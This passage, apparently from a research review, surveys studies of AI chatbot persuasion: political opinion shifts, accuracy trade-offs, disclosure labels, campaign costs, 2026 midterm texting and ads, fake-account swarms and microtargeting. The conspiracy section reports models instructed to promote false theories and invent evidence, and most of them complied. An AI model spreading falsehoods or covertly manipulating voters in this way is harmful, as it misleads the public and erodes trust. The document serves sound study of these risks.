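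The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to imitate the patient listening of successful doorstep canvassers, did worse than the simple instruction. Listening may still work when people do it, since participants may doubt that a machine can sympathise with them.

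Several of these gains came with a loss of accuracy.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (points) | Accurate share of its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.5 | About 13 percentage points lower |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 | About 2 percentage points lower |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 across all models | For the later GPT-4o, 62% instead of 78% |

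The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. People still hear the false ones, and in the 2026 study participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were wrong.

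In the advertisement study, Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same kind of instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit, which casts some doubt on their importance. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across 4,790 transcripts, people did not change their minds more when the chatbot gave more sources and numbers, but they did when it urged them to take some concrete action. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person already seems convinced. The experiment at human speed is better evidence that volume matters, because the researchers controlled how much each model could write, but it doesn't show that every model becomes more persuasive when told to use more facts.

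### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

The harms described earlier began with false beliefs about facts, such as that strangers had come to steal children, whereas political opinions such as support for a higher minimum wage aren't simply true or false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could make people believe false factual claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

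In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost the same effects and almost never refused. One participant who started 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour was 99% confident after the conversation.

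The truth had some advantage in the first experiment. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. People who were won over typically came to think there might be some truth to the theory, while some who heard the case against it stopped believing it almost entirely.

The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief about as well, but the increase in belief when it argued for a theory fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its case was weaker. Accurate statements can still mislead, because a chatbot can describe real government secrecy and leave out the evidence against the particular plot.

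In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, but the developers of the other three had not done so. A safeguard in one company's product does not affect models that people can download and alter.

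After the first experiment, the chatbot told people in a second conversation that it had misled them, then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started, and the person who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. Conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came at once and from the same source as the lie, and it addressed exactly what each person had heard. Someone misled at home might wait weeks for a correction or never see one, and would have less reason to trust it.

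Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Conversations for a theory raised it by at most 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly more than chance. People may hold back from posting because they worry about looking foolish. If so, AI might convince many individuals without prompting the kind of forwarding that spread the kidnapping rumours in India. However, more dangerous rumours might spread more easily, because a warning about kidnappers makes the sender look like a concerned neighbour, while a post about a faked moon landing exposes its author to ridicule.

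The study has no human persuaders, so it can't show how much better or worse a person would have done with the same lies. It also provides little evidence about firm believers or firm sceptics, because the researchers asked each participant to name a theory they were unsure about.

### Whether it helps to know who is talking

Mercier argues that people consider a speaker's competence and motives before accepting a claim. If he is right, telling people they are talking to a machine might protect them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this.

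Early studies disagreed about whether labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, lists one experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label, and others in which the label had little or no such effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older people,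 though, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations rather than written messages. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice about the chatbot. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified what it would argue for, how, and that it should hide its aim.

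| What participants saw | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group said so afterwards, including those who had seen no label. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do gave them new information, and it halved the shift. People who saw the instructions also came up with more objections and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot. The notice combined several disclosures, including that the chatbot meant to conceal its purpose, which might put off people who would accept an open attempt to persuade them.

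A general warning about AI persuasion may help people resist it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that chatbots can be set up to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. This reduced the change in their opinions by roughly half, though that was only about 2 points, and their trust in AI generally did not fall significantly. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

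The two studies are consistent if what protects people is the suspicion that someone wants to change their mind. This supports Mercier's account, since people do discount a source once they have a reason to question its motives. It also shows that they often don't look for such a reason themselves, even when talking to a machine about politics.

An honest disclosure depends on whoever runs the chatbot, and a covert propagandist would not provide one. General warnings avoid this problem because schools, governments or platforms can give them. However, people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and neither study tested this. A warning that makes people resist a manipulative chatbot could also make them resist one that gives them good reasons to abandon a false belief.

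### What paid participants can tell us

The participants in all these experiments agreed to take part, mostly for money. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and required them to complete at least two exchanges before ending a conversation. The results leave out people who would never argue about politics with a stranger online, and those people may be harder or easier to persuade.

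The choice of issues also tends to make the effects larger. The debaters picked stances they expected to argue well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately used issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. These choices make sense for testing whether a label or warning works, because there has to be an effect to reduce. But they make the average shifts a poor guide to what would happen on a question people have argued about all their lives.

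The difference between two persuaders in the same experiment is more reliable than the size of either one's effect, because both faced the same participants and issues. But AI's lead of 5 or 6 points over experts may not carry over to ordinary life. Nobody in these experiments argued the other side, whereas in an election the other party would have a chatbot too, and voters would hear from friends and newspapers between conversations.

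The comparison also assumes that AI replaces a human persuader. If a campaign uses a chatbot in place of volunteers, it gains only the difference between their effects. If it instead uses the chatbot to reach people no volunteer would have contacted, it gains the chatbot's whole effect, which in the 2026 study was about 13 points at first and 2 some months later. That gain still depends on people staying in the conversation, because someone who leaves after one reply will have read only a few of the AI's 37 claims. The evidence from the slowed-down models suggests that the AI would then lose much of its advantage over a person.

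## What low cost adds when attention is scarce

Holding a million persuasive conversations through human staff requires recruiting thousands of people, paying them, and trusting them to follow instructions. Trust is a particular problem in covert work, because staff can expose it. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts before the 2016 US election, employed hundreds of people, and some of them described the work to journalists. Using a language model costs a few cents per conversation, allows thousands of conversations at once, and reduces the number of people who could expose the operation. A small group could therefore attempt a campaign that used to require a government's budget.

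This argument does not require AI to be more persuasive than people. Olejnik argues in *Weaponising AI* (2026) that political actors can now shape attitudes by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without clever psychological profiling. An early experiment supports the point about plausible text. According to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), researchers showed 8,221 Americans either real articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, or articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the real ones. When people improved the instructions and discarded the weaker articles, the AI propaganda was at least as persuasive on average.

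But the people in that experiment read the articles because researchers gave them the articles to read. A propagandist who can write a thousand articles for the price of one still has to find readers, and cheap writing can make that harder. Suppose a voter answers one political text message a month, however many arrive. If campaigns increase the number they send her from ten a month to a hundred, the share she answers falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, and the number of conversations stays the same. A campaign could still gain by sending more than its rivals, but total persuasion would not grow.

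### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) combined exposure and persuasive effect to estimate what a campaign would pay for each person it wins over. They used the roughly 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, so a campaign would need about 20 conversations to gain one supporter. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to and compared them with video advertising.

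| Method | Cost of each contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Unskippable YouTube video | $0.05 | $100 |

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations, so each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising. The AI itself cost only about 5 cents per conversation. The table below starts with that campaign in its first row and changes one thing at a time. The last row uses an invented wage of $20 an hour for a person who has four conversations an hour and is as persuasive as the chatbot.

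| Change to the first Meta campaign | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| No change | $74 |
| The AI becomes free | $73 |
| The chatbot becomes half again as persuasive | $49 |
| The same advertising brings in twice as many people | $37 |
| A person replaces the chatbot | $173 |

In this example, AI makes the talking a hundred times cheaper but each persuaded voter only 2.3 times cheaper, because the campaign pays the same for attention with or without AI. Further cuts in the price of AI would save almost nothing, but better persuasion would save more. The third row is based on roughly the lead that newer chatbots had over a human video when Chen and colleagues tested them in 2025.

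Labour is a larger part of the cost of persuasion when each target takes a lot of work. A fraudster who spends weeks pretending to be in love with someone mainly needs time, and AI could greatly reduce the time required. Low cost may therefore add more to harms that involve long attention to one person than to election campaigns, which need a little attention from a great many people.

The comparison with YouTube is much weaker than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video shown as an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest of their experts' guesses, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. At their price of $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter by video would cost $1 if the video kept its full effect, about $7 at the experts' median of 14%, and $100 at 1%. If the chatbot loses none of its effect, advertising is cheaper than even the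 Prolific chatbot as long as the video keeps more than about 2%. Google's own prices, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, would make advertising cheaper still.

The chatbot would probably be less persuasive in a real campaign. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, notes that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. Advertising could also be less cost-effective than the table implies. If its real effect on people's choice of candidate is close to zero, as Kalla and Broockman's 49 field experiments suggest for campaign contact in general elections, then even $100 is far too low. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which method is cheaper.

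Chen and colleagues put more weight on how hard it would be to expand the chatbot campaigns. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and reaching all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Even those estimates may be too high, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to most other senders. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, which again depends on the 1% assumption. At 14%, the gain would be 294,000 votes.

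### Three million text messages

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections give some idea of how many people respond outside a study. Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, uses AI agents to text voters and talk with those who reply. It instructs the agents to listen patiently, like the doorstep canvassers who have done well in field experiments, and a second AI system checks each answer before it is sent. A partner said the firm had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts.

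To estimate how many votes these conversations could change, we need a rate of persuasion. The pro-Harris chatbot in the *Nature* experiment moved likely Trump voters about 4 points on average. The average shift would be the same if one person in 25 switched completely and the other 24 didn't change. We can assume that two-fifths of the effect remains after about a month, as in other experiments.

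| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Texts | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 35,000 |
| Voters who switch, if 1 in 25 does | 1,400 |
| Voters who are still on the new side a month later | 560 |

That is about one vote for every 5,400 texts. At a hypothetical three cents per text, the campaigns would have paid about $64 for each person who switched and $161 for each person who had not switched back a month later.

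The calculation is only illustrative, and several of its assumptions probably inflate the result. It counts everyone who replied as an opponent, but many people who answer a Democratic campaign presumably support it already. It also counts the whole 4-point shift as changed votes, although many people may only have become a little less hostile to Harris. The people in the experiment had agreed to take part and talked for about six minutes, while someone who gets a text can stop after one reply. Some of the firm's agents were only informing voters or asking what they cared about. The figures come from a company that sells the service, and there was no control group.

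Other assumptions may be too cautious. The Vector partner said 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. One woman told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and said she had never told anyone before. A campaign could also text people again shortly before they vote, so that less of the effect fades by then.

Human volunteers could have held this many conversations because so few voters replied. At three an hour, 35,000 conversations take about 11,700 hours, roughly a year's work for six people. Volunteers usually text several voters at once, so they would need fewer hours than that. The AI still saved labour, which matters a good deal to a poor campaign. To hold a million conversations, the firm would have to send about 86 million texts, and probably more if voters grew tired of them.

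Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, shows what the tool can do for a small campaign. His team sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the agent. On the same assumptions as before, 16 would switch to him and about six would still support him a month later. The campaign planned to have human phone bankers follow up, and Parsi himself phoned everyone who had raised concerns about the AI. Those calls may have helped him more than the chatbot's arguments did, although without the chatbot he might not have known whom to call.

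### The 2026 midterms

Most of the money spent on AI persuasion at those elections went to advertisements rather than conversations. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements by the last weekend before the 3 November vote. Republicans sponsored most of them. Sponsors spent over $187 million promoting the advertisements, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

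That works out at more than $600,000 per advertisement. AI can make a video for very little money, but the campaign was still expensive because the sponsors had to pay to show it to people.

The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI-generated video of Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative.

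The advertisements may still have had an effect. Without them, the Democrats might have won by more, or by less if the advertisements annoyed people. There was no control group, so we can't tell. The result does count against the stronger prediction that a large volume of AI material would visibly decide a national election. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, since viewers can't argue with an advertisement as they can with a chatbot.

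Covert foreign campaigns also seem to have had trouble finding an audience. CNA describes several that researchers and companies identified before the vote:

- Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, studied three groups of China-linked accounts on X. Most of the attention they received came from within their own circles.
- Doppelgänger, a long-running operation that the Russian state backs, used more than 50 fake accounts and more than 150,000 posts on X, with over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. It was aimed at Israeli and French elections as well as American ones.
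- A campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025, according to OpenAI. Most were about relations between the United States and Iran, and they appeared more often after the two countries went to war in February 2026.

Graphika's finding about who responded is more useful than counts of posts and articles, which measure only effort. If a thousand automated accounts repeat a claim to one another, the claim may look popular in the platform's statistics while hardly any voters see it. US intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts to be minimal overall.

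### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had expected something like this. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that chatbots change people's minds in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He therefore doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as its critics fear or its enthusiasts hope.

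Simon had made a similar case about the 2024 elections with Sacha Altay. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon added that people are sceptical of political messages in general, and that AI gives people who make misinformation only a limited advantage over the methods they already had. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that most people will keep seeing little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

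David Rand, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* experiment, which produced some of the strongest results, agrees that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) calls this a high bar to clear.

About 98 or 99 of every hundred campaign texts led to no conversation, which supports Simon's argument. His argument applies best to persuaders who have to find an audience. It applies much less to companies whose chatbots people consult every day, because those companies already have people's attention.

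Three replies to Simon deserve some weight. The first is that successful covert persuasion is hard to detect. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might have gone unnoticed, and that a campaign's targets have a reason not to publicise it. Researchers also catch clumsy operations more easily, so the known cases may be worse than average at reaching real people. False claims that spread through private messages, like the Indian kidnapping rumours, are especially hard to track.

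This is a good reason not to treat the known campaigns as a complete list, but it can't by itself show that successful hidden campaigns exist. The larger a campaign's effect, the harder it would be to hide. One that moved millions of votes ought to show up as a gap between polls and results, or as a sudden change of opinion that nobody could explain, though one that moved a few thousand would leave no trace. The British government's AI Security Institute says there is currently little evidence that anyone is using AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, but that this may change.

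Another reply is that campaigns are still learning. Katie Harbath, a consultant who formerly worked in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that they seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". The first campaigns to use a technology may use it badly, so failure in 2026 is not strong evidence that they will fail in 2030. The obvious thing for them to learn is how to get more people to reply. But their rivals would be learning too, and voters would be learning to ignore them.

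The third reply is that a few votes can decide a close contest. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If the 560 voters in the text-message example had all lived in Florida and switched from Bush to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 1,120 votes and Gore would have won. In 2020 a candidate won an Iowa seat in the US House of Representatives by six votes, about as many as Parsi's 400 conversations might have produced.

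A small effect can therefore have a large consequence, but somebody has to apply it in the right place. The 560 voters were spread over many districts, and nobody knows beforehand which contest will come down to six votes. Other things could also have decided Florida in 2000, such as the weather or the design of a ballot paper. AI adds a good deal of risk in such a contest if it consistently helps one side, or if the side it helps would do much more damage in office. If it is just one more random influence on close elections, it changes who wins some of them without making the outcomes worse on average.

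### What voters think of it

Whether people reply depends partly on what they think of a campaign that uses a chatbot to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted about a political issue that mattered to them. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

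People in both countries rated the chatbot worse on five of the six measures. They found it less acceptable, more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds and less likely to do good. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought less of the organisation behind it. An open attempt to persuade drew similar objections whoever made it. On the sixth measure, willingness to take part, the study did not find the same penalty for AI in both countries. People may dislike the practice but still be almost as willing to answer.

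Participants were reacting to a description, so they might behave differently if they received a real message. Some voters may even prefer a chatbot. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-aligned group, told CBS News that some people who won't speak to an organiser at the door are willing to talk to a chatbot.

The price per conversation leaves out the harm this dislike does to an honest campaign. If a campaign sends a hundred texts to get one or two conversations, the people who don't reply may also notice that it used a machine, and the damage among them could outweigh the votes it gains. A covert campaign avoids this harm as long as nobody finds out. Most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI.

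### Counterfeiting a majority

All of these campaigns try to win people over one at a time. Coordinated fake accounts could instead mislead people about what others think. People often call a group of AI-run accounts that does this an *AI swarm*. Each account can have its own history and style, answer questions, and disagree with the others about small things. Older automated accounts mostly repeated the same text, which made them easier to catch, and convincing fake accounts needed a person to run them.

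Suppose a town's online group has 30 regular contributors, of whom 10 want to protest outside a hostel for asylum seekers and 20 do not. If 15 fake accounts join and support the protest, 25 of the 45 apparent members are in favour, so the view of a third of the real contributors looks like the majority view. Some of the 20 may change their minds to fit in, and others may keep their opinions but stop expressing them.

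Operating inside an existing group avoids much of the problem of attention. The members are already reading it, so the operator doesn't have to buy advertisements or wait for replies to texts. The operator also needs very few accounts, as long as they are in the right place. AI's low cost is more useful here than in an election campaign, because most of the expense of running 15 believable personas for six months is labour.

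A fake majority could matter most where people act only if they expect others to. Suppose 100 people would each come to a protest if they thought at least 50 others were coming. Nobody comes if nobody expects a crowd, but if fake accounts convince everyone that 50 people have promised to be there, all 100 turn up and the false claim comes true. The accounts only had to mislead people about how many others were coming. They did not have to change anyone's opinion of asylum seekers or, in Granovetter's terms, anyone's threshold for joining.

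In May 2016, without AI, the Internet Research Agency used two fake Facebook pages to call opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both. AI would make it possible to run such operations in many more places at once, with fewer people who could expose them.

How much that adds is uncertain, because swarms face obstacles. The accounts must first get into groups where real people talk, and the China-linked accounts that Graphika studied mostly failed to reach anyone but each other. Platforms can demand a phone number or proof of identity, which makes each account more expensive even if the text is cheap. In a small town, people may know their neighbours and wonder who the 15 newcomers are. A swarm promoting a protest also fails if it convinces only a few people, because they will go home when they find nobody else there. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication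 researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach many people, but can have more effect if a politician or an influencer shares their material. In that case, one prominent person helps the operation more than many additional fake accounts would.

### When rival campaigns cancel out

If one party can buy cheap persuasion, so can the other. Suppose each party's chatbot wins over 1,400 of the other's supporters. The margin between them does not change, although 2,800 people have changed sides and both parties have paid for it. AI may therefore add less risk to elections than an experiment with only one chatbot suggests. Parties that already spend heavily against each other will probably do the same with AI.

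Equal spending does not guarantee equal effects. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots moved people considerably further when they argued for the Democratic position on immigration and the minimum wage than when they argued for the Republican one. This result covers only two issues, and others might favour the Republicans. But if one side's case is easier for a chatbot to make, that side would still gain when both adopt the same technology.

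Unequal resources could matter more. If one party holds ten times as many conversations and each works equally well, it wins 14,000 voters from the other party and loses 1,400 to it, which moves the margin by 25,200. The true advantage would be smaller, because the richer party soon runs out of people willing to reply and has to pay more to reach each of the rest. It also isn't obvious which side cheap AI helps. A poor campaign gains most from free labour, as Parsi's did, but a rich one can still buy more advertising. The Republicans' advantage in AI advertisements in 2026 evidently did not prevent their losses.

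Persuasion can cancel out in the vote count and still do harm. If one party convinces 1,400 people of a lie about immigrants and the other convinces 1,400 people of a lie about the police, the election result stays the same and 2,800 people believe something false. Fakes from both sides also make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Ahmed considers this gradual loss of trust a bigger threat than changed votes, and it would not show up in election results.

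In many of the worst historical cases, the persuader had no effective rival. A government that controls the media can silence its rivals, as the Nazis did on German radio. It also already has an audience, so it could use cheap AI without paying for attention. The AI would save it the labour of loyal officials and propagandists, some of whom might otherwise have refused the work.

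## What targeting adds

Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency posed as a Black American group on Facebook and ran an advertisement urging people to boycott the vote. Facebook let advertisers choose users by their interests, and the agency chose interests such as "Malcolm X" and "African American history" (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*).

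The agency did two things that are both called targeting. *Tailoring* means fitting the message to what the sender knows about the recipient. The agency did this by writing its advertisement for Black readers. *Audience selection* means choosing whom to address because they are easy or important to persuade. The agency did this by paying Facebook to show the advertisement to people who were probably Black. Campaigns often do both at once, but AI could improve one without improving the other.

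### What happens to the data

In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), participants first gave ten facts about themselves, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Software then gave GPT-4 between one and nine of these facts and instructed it to write an argument of about 200 words that would persuade that person, without mentioning the facts or letting the reader notice the tailoring. The facts could still influence the model's choice of arguments and tone, so a retired soldier and a student might get different reasons for supporting NATO. Each would see one ordinary message and couldn't tell that the other's was different.

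Selection starts with a list of people. An analyst needs some facts about everyone on the list and, for a smaller group, a record of who changed their minds after a message. A program finds which facts went with a change of mind and uses them to score everyone, and the campaign contacts the people with the highest scores. They can all get the same message, since selection only determines who receives it.

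### Cambridge Analytica and earlier targeting

Campaigns targeted voters long before chatbots existed. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Republican campaigns in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator investigated the company, examining its computers and more than 300,000 documents (ICO, 2020).

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected in all. Kogan used the pages that people had "liked" to predict their personalities. His company sold data on about 30 million American voters to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which matched it to electoral rolls and commercial records by name, date of birth and location. Cambridge Analytica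 then predicted each voter's party and other traits, and grouped similar people into possible audiences for advertisements.

The company's marketing claimed "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably exaggerated. The datasets it found ranged from 10 facts on each of 30 million people to 3,000 on each of 100 million, and the Facebook likes covered only 30 million. Someone in all of these datasets would have had a little over 4,000 data points, although the ICO's list was incomplete.

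The company's methods were also ordinary. It relied mostly on free, widely used data science software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some of its staff doubted the results and worried about what the company was telling the public. The investigators found no evidence that it had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries. They could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and they did not try to measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. The case is good evidence that a company can collect personal data on a huge scale, but we can learn very little from it about how well targeting works.

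Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested that directly, according to MIT News' *Study*, published by the university where several of them worked. They first assigned more than 23,000 people to watch one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or to read only basic information. A program learned from the results which ad worked best on which kind of person. The researchers then showed some of another 5,000 people the ad that had done best overall, and others the ad the program had picked for them.

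Matching advertisements to people could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, matched ones would move it by about 5. But matching on one trait, such as political party, was enough to get this gain, and using up to four traits did not increase it. The gain also differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

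A campaign could not get this gain by guessing. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. AI can write the different versions cheaply, but someone still has to test them on thousands of people. Rand also points out that a campaign seldom finds out how a particular person voted, whereas a shop learns whether its customers bought the product.

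### Tests of tailored AI messages

In 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts tested GPT-4's tailored messages on 8,587 Americans. One group received messages tailored to false details about them, so a Republican might get an argument written for a Democrat.

| Message from GPT-4 | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailored to true facts about the reader | 4.8 |
| Tailored to false facts | 3.1 |
| Not tailored | 6.2 |

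The untailored message did best, although its lead over correct tailoring could be due to chance. Giving the model more facts did not help either. Messages tailored to false facts did clearly worse than the untailored message. If a campaign's predictions are as unreliable as Cambridge Analytica's seem to have been, it might therefore do better by sending everyone the same good argument.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also represent different groups' beliefs inaccurately, or may write for a typical Democrat when real Democrats disagree with one another. The one difference they found between groups was that tailored messages were more persuasive to people aged 46 or over than to younger people.

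Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 received each participant's age, race, religion, income, occupation, party and several other details. Its messages generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, but tailored messages had no clear advantage over a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about 2 points, so any real gain was probably smaller than that. The researchers caution that details harder to obtain might matter more.

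Live debates gave a more worrying result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online against either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the pairs of debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, it was not significantly more persuasive than a person. The same facts did not measurably help human debaters.

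This suggests that GPT-4 used the information better than people did. But the key comparison for targeting is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it, and that difference is less certain than the one between the informed GPT-4 and humans. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also notes that tailoring in this experiment worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

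Tailoring can easily get credit for an effect that the rest of the message produced. In three of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots knew participants' political preferences. A later analysis singled out personalisation as the most effective strategy, but every participant in those experiments had received it. According to Yazan and colleagues, a fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

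Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence on targeting is mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or none in others. The 19-model study, the largest, found a gain of less than half a point. People tell a chatbot what they think and why during a conversation, so knowing their age and income beforehand may add little.

Some psychologists argue that targeting by personality or moral values would work better than targeting by demographics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used AI to match political advertisements to people's personalities and found small, consistent gains across four studies. They estimate that matching would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But this estimate comes from a simulation that counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of a persuasiveness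 scale. Chen and colleagues criticised this sort of rating as a poor guide to real changes of mind. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched advertisements in three studies and found that the warnings did not eliminate the advantage of matching.

### Chat histories and other richer data

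Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have told it about a failing marriage, a debt or a quarrel with a brother, details that electoral rolls don't contain. A persuader with access to those conversations would know which fears to mention and which objections to expect, so the weak results for demographic targeting may not apply.

For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and responded to advice.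 The study did not test whether the chatbot could change people's minds about something it had been told to argue for, and many users have much longer histories with chatbots than five days.

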